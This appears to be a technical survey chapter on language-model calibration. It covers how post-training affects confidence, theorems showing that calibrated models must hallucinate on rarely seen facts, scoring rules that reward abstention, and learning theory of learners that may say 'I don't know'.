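The explanation depends on log loss, which much of post-training doesn't use. Reinforcement training on checkable problems rewards right answers, which favours a model that always gives its most likely answer. Suppose that, for some kind of question, the model's top answer is right 70% of the time and its second answer 30%. Sampling the two in those proportions earns an average reward of $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$. Always giving the top answer earns 0.70, so training pushes the probability of sampling that answer towards 100% while its accuracy stays at 70%.

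Many of the post-trained models in the evaluations were overconfident. The cleanest comparison is between three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses, again with log loss, were fairly well calibrated. A version also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred response in each of many pairs, was much less well calibrated. DPO isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense. In their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Nakkiran and colleagues widened their claim from "RL instruction-tuning" to "instruction-tuning procedures".

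Two papers from 2026 support the same conclusion, although their measures of confidence differ. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement training raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and made calibration worse, even as accuracy improved. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through the stages of Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe. Confident errors, which it defines by token probabilities, reached 3.83% after the final reinforcement stage. That was 13.7 times the base model's rate and 37% above the rate after preference training. Token probabilities were already sharper after the supervised stage, so training with log loss on a new set of examples may also change confidence.

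Reinforcement training need not have this effect, since developers choose the reward. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a reward that combines correctness with agreement among samples. This reward acts directly on the distribution of answers, and the model doesn't have to state its confidence as a number.

### Does reasoning break calibration?

Chain-of-thought reasoning spoiled the calibration of base models on both mathematics datasets by making them underconfident. On GSM8K, the most frequent answer was almost always right, even when only a weak plurality of samples agreed on it. If 30 of 50 samples agree on an answer and such answers are nearly always right, sampled confidence is 60% but accuracy is close to 100%. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

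Müller, Popovič and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026). They found that agreement among ten samples was well calibrated even after long reasoning, while token-based and stated confidence were not. Their benchmark contains 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven datasets, most of them scientific.

This contradicts a general claim that reasoning breaks calibration, but not the theory, which gives no reason to expect calibration after reasoning and doesn't rule it out. The measurements also differ. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues had models judge each option separately as correct or incorrect, and measured how often the samples agreed. Their main summary is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be perfect even if accuracy were always half the confidence.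 They also report ECE and calibration plots. They left base models out of this experiment because those models handled long answers poorly, so it can't replicate the central finding about pretraining.

Agreement was far less reliable in Ding's (2026) audit, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, which used 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, and the model's overall ECE was 0.41. In this audit, reasoning lowered the ECE of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini from 0.30 to 0.22. The data came from 53 students who wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, but Ding repeated part of the test with a known version of GPT-4.1 and again found an ECE of 0.41.

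*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) isolates the effect of reasoning by switching the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing their weights. It measures the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. For example, if four samples are wrong and three of them give the same answer, this chance is 0.5. The chance was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, rising from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. It was also higher in all nine comparisons limited to problems on which both modes produced at least two errors.

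But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14%. So a reasoning model is wrong less often, which reduces overconfidence, but when it is wrong its samples agree more, which increases overconfidence. Which effect is larger probably depends on how hard the questions are, and that could explain much of the disagreement between these studies.

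### The adapter probe

If the theory is right, calibration should be worst where a model's answers are hardest to predict from the question. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and all three styles of response. They sampled 50 responses to each training question and reduced each response to its final answer. Then they trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter to produce those answers directly from the question. For chain-of-thought responses, the adapter had to predict the final answer without generating the reasoning first.

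The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answer distribution $\pi_x$ and the adapter's distribution $q$, averaged over 2,000 questions kept out of the training:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log q(B_x(y)\mid x)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(\pi_x)\bigr].$$

The entropy $H(\pi_x)$ measures how spread out the model's answers are. Subtracting it avoids penalising the adapter for variation that nobody could predict. The score is zero if the adapter reproduces the distribution exactly.

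Models with a low score also had a low calibration error. The high scores and large errors came from the chain-of-thought runs and from the smallest model when it answered in sentences. That last case is an exception to the rule that base models giving direct answers are calibrated at every size, but its combination of a high score and a large error fits the theory. However, the experiment has only fifteen points, all from one dataset and one family of models, and most of the pattern comes from the difference between chain-of-thought and direct answers.

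The probe is a much narrower substitute for capacity measures such as VC dimension and fat-shattering dimension, which describe everything a class of predictors could do. It tests whether one model, with one kind of adapter, can learn to map a question to the distribution of its own answers. The result depends on the questions, as any indicator of calibration must, and the test needs no answer key. However, no theorem turns the probe's score into a bound on calibration error, and a larger adapter or longer training would change the score.

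Calibration depends on which answers are correct, so a probe that never uses the correct answers has to assume that the model already used those in its pretraining text to remove every easy error. Without this assumption, the probe can fail completely. If a model were fine-tuned to answer "Sydney" to every question, an adapter would learn this distribution almost perfectly, but the model's sampled confidence would be 100% and its accuracy near zero. Preference and reinforcement training can also make answers more predictable without making them equally more accurate, so a low score is weak evidence of calibration in a post-trained model.

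*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also works without access to correct answers. It trains a confidence estimate on yes/no observations of whether samples agree. Agreement tracked accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset, but any error that the samples share carries over into the confidence estimate.

The same problem arises for base models when the training text is wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their explanation to fail on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. A model that repeats a myth as often as people do may be calibrated to its training text but overconfident about the facts.

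The explanation also doesn't extend to stated confidence. Pretraining fits the probability of the words "I'm 90% sure" to how often such words occur in similar text, and the argument doesn't connect the stated 90% to the distribution of the model's own answers. A base model could therefore have well-calibrated sampled confidence but state useless percentages. Developers who want reliable stated confidence have to train for it separately, and users who rely on sampled confidence instead have to generate many responses to each question.

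## The proof that calibrated language models must make some errors

Section 5 gave reasons to expect pretraining to produce calibrated models. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a model that is calibrated in their sense must generate false statements about some kinds of facts, at a rate close to the fraction of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

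The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday or what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. Nobody can work these out from other facts. The theorem doesn't cover arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule and apply it to sums it has never seen.

### Estimating what the data left out

The proof uses a method for estimating how much is missing from a sample, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose ten birthday notices mention Albert Einstein four times, Marie Curie three times and three other people once each. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of notices about people who appear only once, which is 3 out of 10, so about 30% of future notices from the same source should be about someone not mentioned in these ten.

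We can see why by removing one of the ten notices at random and treating it as the next to arrive. The person it mentions is missing from the other nine only if that person appeared just once in the ten, which has a probability of 3/10. Ten notices give only a crude estimate, but with a million, the estimate is within 0.006 of the true share with 99% probability, whatever the distribution.

This singleton rate is a share of notices, not people. Three of the five people in the example appear only once, but they account for three of the ten notices, so the singleton rate is 30%, not 60%.

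### The theorem of 2023

Kalai and Vempala choose a setting that makes errors easier to avoid. Every training document is true and contains at most one fact, the documents are independent draws from a fixed source, and the model writes without a prompt. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that a document from the source contains the statement $y$, and let $g(y)$ be the probability that the model's output contains it. A statement counts as true if $p(y)>0$. The model is calibrated if, among statements it generates with the same probability, the average of $p(y)$ equals that probability.

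Here is a calibrated model in a world with four statements:

| Statement | Status | $p$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | True, in the training data | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | True, in the training data | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | True, not in the training data | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| D | False | 0 | 0.1 |

The model gives C and D a probability of 0.1 each, which is also the average of $p$ over the two. The model's total for unseen statements, 0.2, is correct, but it doesn't distinguish the true one from the false one, so it generates a falsehood 10% of the time. With 999 falsehoods like D instead of one, nearly all of the 0.2 would go to falsehoods.

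Let $F$ be the set of true statements, $H$ the set of false ones, $n$ the number of documents and $\mathrm{sr}$ the singleton rate. With probability at least 99%, the share of false statements in the model's output satisfies

$$g(H)\ge \mathrm{sr}-\mathrm{Mis}(g,p)-300\,\frac{|F|}{|H|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

The miscalibration $\mathrm{Mis}(g,p)$ is half the sum, over all statements $y$, of the gap between $g(y)$ and the average of $p$ in the same probability bin. The theorem assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected probability.

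The proof starts with the Good–Turing estimate, which implies that the source gives unseen facts a total probability of about $\mathrm{sr}$. A calibrated model must give unseen statements about the same total probability. Since the model cannot tell which few of these statements are true, almost all of that probability goes to false ones.

No general lower bound on the error rate can be much higher. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple algorithm that memorises the training facts, gives them a total probability of $1-\mathrm{sr}$ and spreads the remaining probability evenly over all unseen statements. It is nearly calibrated, and its error rate is at most $\mathrm{sr}$.

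The third term can be large, however. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the term for birthdays is 300/364, or 0.82. With a singleton rate of 20%, the theorem then gives no bound at 99% certainty. It is much more informative for statements of who ate what, where, when and why, because the false combinations vastly outnumber the true ones.

### From generating statements to judging them

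Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a more general argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They argue that anyone with a well-calibrated model that generated only valid statements could use its probabilities to tell valid statements from errors. If telling them apart is hard, generating only valid statements must be hard too.

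Take a finite set of plausible texts and split it into valid texts $\mathcal V$ and errors $\mathcal E$. The training distribution $p$ contains only valid texts. The model is a distribution $\hat p$, and its error rate is $\mathrm{err}=\hat p(\mathcal E)$. In the judging task, a fair coin decides whether the next text comes from $p$ or is a uniformly random error. The judge accepts a text $x$ as valid if $\hat p(x)>1/|\mathcal E|$ and rejects it otherwise. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the judge's misclassification rate, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Then for every model,

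$$\mathrm{err}\ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta,\qquad \delta=|\hat p(\mathcal T)-p(\mathcal T)|,$$

where $\mathcal T$ is the set of texts the judge accepts. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration at a single threshold. It compares how often the model generates texts from $\mathcal T$ with how often such texts occur in the training source.

Suppose there are 1,000 people, so that 1,000 possible statements about their birthdays are valid and 364,000 are errors. The source mentions each person's birthday equally often, but the training data covers only 800 of them. The model reproduces those 800 birthdays at the right rate and spreads the remaining 20% of its probability evenly over the 73,000 possible statements about the other 200 people.

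- Each known birthday has probability 1/1,000, so the judge accepts it.
- Each guess has probability 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the judge rejects them all, including the 200 true ones.
- Those 200 make up 20% of the valid texts, and valid texts are half of the task, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}=0.1$.
- The model and the source both give the accepted statements a total probability of 0.8, so $\delta=0$.

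The bound is $0.2-0.003=0.197$, and the model's actual error rate is $0.2\times364/365$, or 0.199.

The proof treats the two sides of the threshold separately. Above the threshold, each error the judge accepts has a weight of $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ in the judging task, but the model generates it with probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, more than twice that weight. Below the threshold, the judge's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. The model gives rejected texts the same total probability as the source does, to within $\delta$. At most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ of the model's probability on rejected texts can go to valid ones, because each gets no more than $1/|\mathcal E|$, and the rest goes to errors.

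For arbitrary facts, this leads back to the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues now allow prompts, each with one right answer that chance has picked uniformly from a list. The training text may also answer "I don't know", which counts as valid. Since the answers to unseen prompts can't have influenced training, we can imagine drawing them after training has finished. On those prompts the judge can do no better than a coin toss on average, which makes $2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ at least about as large as the missing share of answers. With $N$ training examples and at least $E$ wrong answers to each prompt, the result is, with probability at least 99%,

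$$\mathrm{err}\ge\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of them wrong. The bound approaches 20% only for very large samples. With $\delta=0$, it is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. The term for the number of wrong answers is only $2/364$, or 0.005, so the new theorem gives a much stronger bound for birthdays than the old one did.

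Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the errors. A calibrated model learns how often people decline to answer a question, but their reasons for declining are unrelated to what is missing from the model's training data.

### Abstention and honest doubt

The calibration in these theorems is a property of the distribution of generated text. Section 1 used the word for something else, the match between a model's confidence in its answers and how often they are right. A model can have either property without the other. Here are three ways to handle the 1,000 birthdays, each with 100% confidence in the 800 known ones:

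| Response for the 200 unknown birthdays | False statements | $\delta$ | ECE of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random date, confidence 1/365 | 19.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Random date, confidence 100% | 19.9% | 0 | 0.199 |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 0.2 | 0 |

The first model makes as many errors as the second but reports its uncertainty accurately. If partial information let it get 30% of some group of dates right, it could report 30% confidence in each of those answers. The theorems set a minimum error rate for the model but don't limit how accurately it can report its uncertainty.

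The third model makes no errors. It outputs "I don't know" 20% of the time, which the source in this example never does, so $\delta=0.2$ and the bound falls below zero. By the theorem's standard the model is miscalibrated, although its confidence is perfect. Kalai and colleagues are using this sense of calibration when they write that models which have learned not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated.

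The theorems don't imply that hallucination is inevitable, as Kalai and Vempala noted in 2023. The 2025 paper gives a simple counterexample, a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". The bound is strong for base models because minimising log loss pushes $\delta$ towards zero, by the same kind of argument as in section 5.

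The evidence that real models are calibrated in this sense is indirect. The 2023 and 2025 papers both reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But Kalai and Vempala point out that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from the generative calibration they study.

### Where capacity comes in

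Some errors arise because the model can't represent the right rule, however much data it has. Let $\mathcal G$ be the class of all judges obtainable from a family of language models by choosing the weights and the acceptance threshold, and let $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G)$ be the lowest misclassification rate in the class. If each prompt has exactly one right answer among at least $C$ choices, and abstaining isn't allowed, every model in the family satisfies

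$$\mathrm{err}\ge2\left(1-\frac1C\right)\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G).$$

This bound has no calibration term. The proof uses a threshold drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so the judge accepts each answer with exactly the probability the model gives it. On average, the judge rejects correct answers at a rate of $\mathrm{err}/2$ and accepts wrong ones at a rate of at most $\mathrm{err}/(2(C-1))$. Adding the two rates gives the bound, because some threshold must do at least as well as the average.

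Kalai and colleagues apply the bound to trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two. The prompt "She lost it and was completely out of" should be followed by "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" by "his mind". A trigram model uses only the words "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability in both cases. Any judge built from it accepts "her mind" after both prompts or after neither, so it is wrong for one of the two prompts. The same goes for "his mind", so $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G)=1/2$. With $C=2$, the bound is $2\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=\tfrac12$. Calculating the error directly gives the same value, because a model that writes "her mind" with probability $q$ is wrong with probability $1-q$ after "She" and $q$ after "He", which averages one half.

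When a class is too small, the error comes from $\mathrm{opt}(\mathcal G)$. Birthdays cause the opposite problem, because too many rules are possible. The class of all birthday lists contains every way to assign one date to each person. If we choose one date for each person in any group, then for every subset of these dates, some list makes exactly that subset right, so the class shatters them. It can't shatter two dates for the same person, because no list makes both right. The VC dimension is therefore the number of people.

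Kalai and colleagues present arbitrary facts as a case of high VC dimension, but the dimension doesn't appear in their bound. It would be a poor guide to error rates because it allows for the worst distribution of examples, while the singleton rate measures what a particular training set left out. For example, lists of country capitals have a VC dimension equal to the number of countries, yet models rarely get capitals wrong because each one appears many times in the training data.

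Neither quantity limits how well calibrated a model's stated confidence can be. The trigram model is wrong about the pronoun half the time whatever its probabilities are, so a stated confidence of 50% in each choice would be perfectly calibrated.

### Varying the singleton rate

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appears in the training data. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it. The training data was 10,000 draws from film records listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A generated record counted as false if it matched no real one. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0 to 50%. The bound for a calibrated model would rise twice as fast, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, and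 these models became less calibrated as the singleton rate rose.

Next they deliberately miscalibrated bigram models trained on 5,000 records by counting some of the records twice. In some cases, double-counting 312 records, about 6% of the data, halved the share of false records in the output while the singleton rate stayed fixed.

They then fine-tuned two T5 and two GPT-2 models, all small by current standards, on synthetic biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower singleton rates again led to fewer false statements. At a singleton rate of 27.65%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training reduced T5-Small's false statements by about 40%. Its accuracy on prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" stayed roughly level, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it slowly.

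The timing of the repetition mattered in a way the theorem doesn't predict. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements and early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. In the T5 models, early repetition did not change the final rate. These results are consistent with the lower bound, because miscalibration allows a lower error rate but doesn't guarantee one. But nobody can calculate a model's error rate from its singleton rate and miscalibration. Miao and Kearns found that the coefficients linking the three quantities varied so much between models and datasets that they use the bound only as a qualitative guide. They also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

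### Errors without calibration

Giving up calibration is not enough to avoid errors. Das and Srivastava (2026) proved this in *Innovation*, which takes its title from their name for giving any probability to statements outside the training data. Let $g(U)$ be the total probability a model gives to such statements, $|U|$ their number, and $K$ the largest possible number of true statements. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, then with probability at least 95%

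$$g(H)\ge g(U)\left(1-\frac{20K}{|U|}\right).$$

When $K/|U|$ is one in a thousand, a model that devotes 20% of its output to unseen statements makes false statements at least 19.6% of the time, whether or not it is calibrated. Calibration matters only because it forces a model to give unseen statements some probability. This may explain why repetition helped in Miao and Kearns's experiments, since it shifts probability towards statements the model has seen. Saying "I don't know" also avoids errors, provided that the training data contains it.

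Das and Srivastava also addressed a gap in the 2023 results. Without the assumption that unseen statements have equal expected probabilities, Kalai and Vempala's bound has an error term that grows with the number of documents, so it leaves open whether enough data could eliminate errors. The new analysis removes that term and shows that errors must occur, but it divides the missing probability by $K+1$, so it gives little information about how many. With a million true statements and 20% of the probability missing, the minimum error rate it guarantees for a calibrated model is at most 0.00002%.

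Their experiment only weakly supports the theory in practice. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and had people and four language models judge whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts judged not to be reviews closely followed the share that were new. But texts that fail this test are usually garbled rather than plausible and false.

In the 2023 framework and in Das and Srivastava's, a statement is true only if the source could have produced it, so a correct new deduction would count as false if the source never contains it. Kalai and Vempala exclude such cases by limiting the theorem to arbitrary facts, but many real facts are partly predictable. For example, someone may eat the same lunch every day. A model that learns such patterns can make fewer errors.

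The theory also fails to explain invented references to books and articles, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Publications usually appear many times, on personal pages, in indexes and in other papers' references, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause. A network with more weights than there are articles may still lack room for their titles, because it must also store so much else.

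### Scoring against a declared threshold

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after post-training, even though they can abstain, because of how they are tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even there "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing errors.

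They propose to put a confidence threshold $t$ in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model whose chance of being right is $q$ then has an expected score of

$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

if it answers, so answering pays exactly when $q>t$. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. A model that answers when it should at every threshold has what the 2025 paper calls behavioural calibration. Testers can check this from its right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, without asking for a percentage.

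This score rewards discrimination as well as calibration. The constant model from section 1 is always 70% confident, so at a threshold of 0.75 it should never answer, and it scores 0. The two-level model should answer the 600 questions on which it is 90% confident. It gets 540 right and 60 wrong, for an average score of $(540-3\times60)/1{,}000=0.36$ per question, even though the two models have the same ECE.

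In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions. They added a simple check for guessing, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, without → with check | Wrong, without → with check | Score at a declared penalty of 1 |
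|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first two columns come from questions that didn't mention the scoring. On those questions, the check removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions declared a penalty of 1, the check raised all four scores.

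Most of that reversal comes from having a penalty rather than declaring it, since the check also raised every score when graders deducted a point for each error without telling the models. Declaring the penalty separately raised the unchecked models' scores by 0.03 to 0.20. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

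Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a threshold. A model that abstains well when given a threshold may still misjudge how serious an error would be without one. Their scoring also has only three outcomes, so it gives no credit for a tentative answer such as "I would guess".

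## When a learner can know that it does not know

A model that abstains whenever it lacks a fact avoids the errors on arbitrary facts discussed in the previous section, but it has to recognise which facts it lacks. Since the 1980s, learning theorists have studied learners that must either give the right answer or say "I don't know". VC dimension poorly predicts how often such a learner has to abstain.

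### Answering only when all candidates agree

In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) wanted a computer to learn complicated rules in stages. Their example is the American tax definition of a dependant, which a teacher breaks into simpler concepts such as "is my child or my parent". Later concepts build on earlier ones, so a slightly wrong rule for an early concept would cause errors in later ones. They therefore required the program to be reliable, meaning that it can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know", but its "yes" and "no" answers are never wrong.

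A program that always outputs "I don't know" is also reliable, but it is useless. The second requirement is therefore that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training examples, the program abstains on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs from the same source.

Their learner keeps every candidate rule that fits the examples so far, a set known as the version space. If all the candidates agree on a new input, the learner gives their answer. Otherwise it abstains. If the hypothesis class contains the true rule, that rule is always among the candidates, so a unanimous answer must be right.

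In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) dropped the assumption that inputs come from a fixed source. In their framework, KWIK, an opponent may choose every input. The learner sees the correct output whenever it abstains, and a single inaccurate answer counts as failure. The framework measures a learner by the largest number of abstentions the opponent can force. If the learner abstains only when the remaining candidate rules disagree, each revealed label eliminates at least one of them, so a class of $|H|$ rules requires at most $|H|-1$ abstentions.

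KWIK also covers noisy outcomes, where an accurate answer is a probability within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. Such answers are close to calibrated, because a forecaster whose probabilities are all within $\varepsilon$ of the truth has an ECE of at most $\varepsilon$. For a single biased coin, about 740 abstentions are enough when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, applied as it was to the single prompt in section 2.

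Li and colleagues left open whether some dimension of the class determines the number of abstentions. For yes/no labels without noise, Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found one. Write $H_{x\to y}$ for the rules in $H$ that give input $x$ the label $y$. For a finite class and a learner that may make no mistakes, the dimension is 0 if only one rule is left, and otherwise

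$$D(H)=1+\max_{x}\max_{y}D(H_{x\to y}),$$

where $x$ ranges over the inputs on which the rules in $H$ disagree. $D(H)$ is the length of the longest sequence of inputs that are each still in dispute when they arrive, and it equals the worst-case number of abstentions exactly.

The older Littlestone dimension gives the worst-case number of mistakes for a learner that always answers. Its formula differs only in having $\min_y$ in place of $\max_y$. Unlike a learner that may never err, one that is free to guess can choose the label that would leave the harder problem if correct, so a wrong guess leaves the easier one.

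In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) returned to random inputs. A selective classifier consists of a predictor $f$ and a rule $g$, where $g(x)=1$ means answer and $g(x)=0$ means abstain. With an error counting as a loss of 1, its coverage and risk are

$$\Phi=\Pr(g(x)=1),\qquad R=\Pr(f(x)\neq y\mid g(x)=1).$$

Learning is called perfect if the risk is certain to be zero, whatever the distribution of inputs and whichever rule in the class is true. A perfect learner achieves the largest possible coverage by answering only when all the rules in the version space (those that fit the training data) agree, because any answer it gave when they disagreed would be wrong if one of the dissenting rules were true. Its coverage is therefore the probability that the rules agree on a new input. To check a particular input, one can add it to the training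 data once with each label. If some rule in the class fits the data with one label and some rule fits it with the other, the learner must abstain.

### One positive among 1,000 inputs

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 inputs is positive, so the class contains 1,000 rules, one for each possible positive input. Its VC dimension is 1, because any single input can have either label but no rule makes two inputs positive.

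Suppose exactly one of 1,000 inputs is positive and the learner may never err. It can't be sure of the first input's label, so it has to abstain. If that input turns out to be negative, 999 candidates remain, and the learner can't be sure of the next one either. An opponent who saves the positive input for last can force 999 abstentions before the learner knows that the remaining input must be positive.

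Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, use this kind of example to show that allowing a learner one mistake can remove its need to abstain. The learner answers "negative" until the positive input arrives, is wrong on that input, and from then on knows every label.

One mistake doesn't always help this much. Consider 1,000 threshold rules on a line, each of which labels inputs positive up to some point and negative beyond it. This class also has VC dimension 1, and it also costs 999 abstentions if no mistakes are allowed. Zhang and Chaudhuri's formula for thresholds gives the other values:

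| Mistakes allowed | Worst case for one positive | Worst case for 1,000 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 999 |
| 1 | 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 1 | 18 |

Each worst case is the total number of mistakes and abstentions. Two classes with the same VC dimension can differ by a factor of 44 when one mistake is allowed, and both are very hard when no mistakes are allowed. The Littlestone dimension does not predict the first row either. It is 1 for the one-positive class and stays at 1 with infinitely many inputs, even though no finite number of abstentions is then enough.

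Random inputs are easier for the learner than inputs chosen by an opponent, but it must still abstain often to be certain of its answers. After 1,000 uniform draws from the 1,000 inputs, the learner has seen about 63% of them. If the positive input has not yet appeared, the learner must abstain on the other 37%, although answering "negative" everywhere would be wrong on only 0.1% of inputs. Until the positive input appears, the abstention rate equals the share of inputs not yet seen, which the Good–Turing method estimates.

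For a finite class $F$ and $m$ training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener guarantee with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

$$\Phi\ge1-\frac1m\left(|F|\ln2+\ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

If there are fewer inputs than rules, the number of inputs replaces $|F|$. With 1,000 rules and $\delta=0.05$, perfect learning with 90% coverage takes about 7,000 examples. An ordinary learner that picks any rule consistent with the data needs only about 100 examples for an error rate of at most 10%, because its bound grows with the logarithm of $|F|$. The gap is real, because for some distributions the number of examples needed for perfect learning must grow in proportion to $|F|$.

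With infinitely many rules, coverage can be zero even when the VC dimension is finite. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the inputs on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with a straight line between the arcs separating the labels. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. But between any two neighbouring sample points, the arc bulges towards the other arc, and some line that fits all the data cuts off that bulge. The lines that fit the data disagree about every new point, so the coverage is zero for any sample size.

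### What governs abstention instead

The examples suggest that disagreement among the remaining candidates is what to measure. When an opponent chooses the inputs, the measure is the length of the longest run of inputs on which the candidates disagree. For random inputs, it is the probability that the remaining candidates disagree, which depends on the class, the distribution and the labels seen so far.

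El-Yaniv and Wiener also use this to define a capacity measure, the VC dimension of the family of all regions on which some version space could be unanimous after $n$ examples. In the one-positive case, $n$ negative examples make the learner certain of exactly those $n$ inputs, which could be any $n$ of the 1,000. The VC dimension of the regions is therefore at least $n$, although that of the rules is 1. More data doesn't automatically raise coverage, because it can make the regions more complex.

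The guarantee depends on the smallest number of training examples that would leave the same version space. That number is one if the positive input has appeared, and otherwise it is the number of distinct negative examples. For straight-line classifiers and inputs from a mixture of normal distributions, it grows only like a power of $\log m$, so the guaranteed coverage approaches 100%, although the arcs are a bad case for the same classifiers.

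When labels are noisy, no learner can be certain to avoid errors. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, instead require the learner to match the best rule in the class wherever it answers. The share of inputs it rejects depends on the disagreement coefficient, which is the ratio of the share of inputs on which a set of rules disagree to the largest share on which any one of them differs from the best rule. In the one-positive example with uniform inputs, any two rules differ on only 0.2% of inputs, but every input has some disagreement among the 1,000 rules, so the coefficient is $1/0.002=500$.

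All the zero-error guarantees assume that the true rule is in the class. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that without this assumption, a learner that may never err can be forced to abstain without limit, even if it has a single candidate rule that is wrong on at most one unknown input out of infinitely many. This happens because searching for the exception is the same as the one-positive problem.

### Certified deferral for a fixed model

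Nobody can list the rules that fit a language model's training data, and even if someone could, those rules would give conflicting answers to nearly every unseen question about arbitrary facts. Practical methods instead use a finished model as is and accept a small error rate. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, studies the simplest such policy, in which the model answers if its stated confidence is at least a threshold $\tau$ and otherwise passes the question to a person.

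Recalibration alone can't improve this policy. If the recalibration map $g$ is strictly increasing, the questions with $g(c)\ge\tau$ are exactly those with $c\ge g^{-1}(\tau)$. So for any threshold on the recalibrated confidence, there is a threshold on the original confidence that keeps the same answers, with the same coverage and errors. The AUROC doesn't change either.

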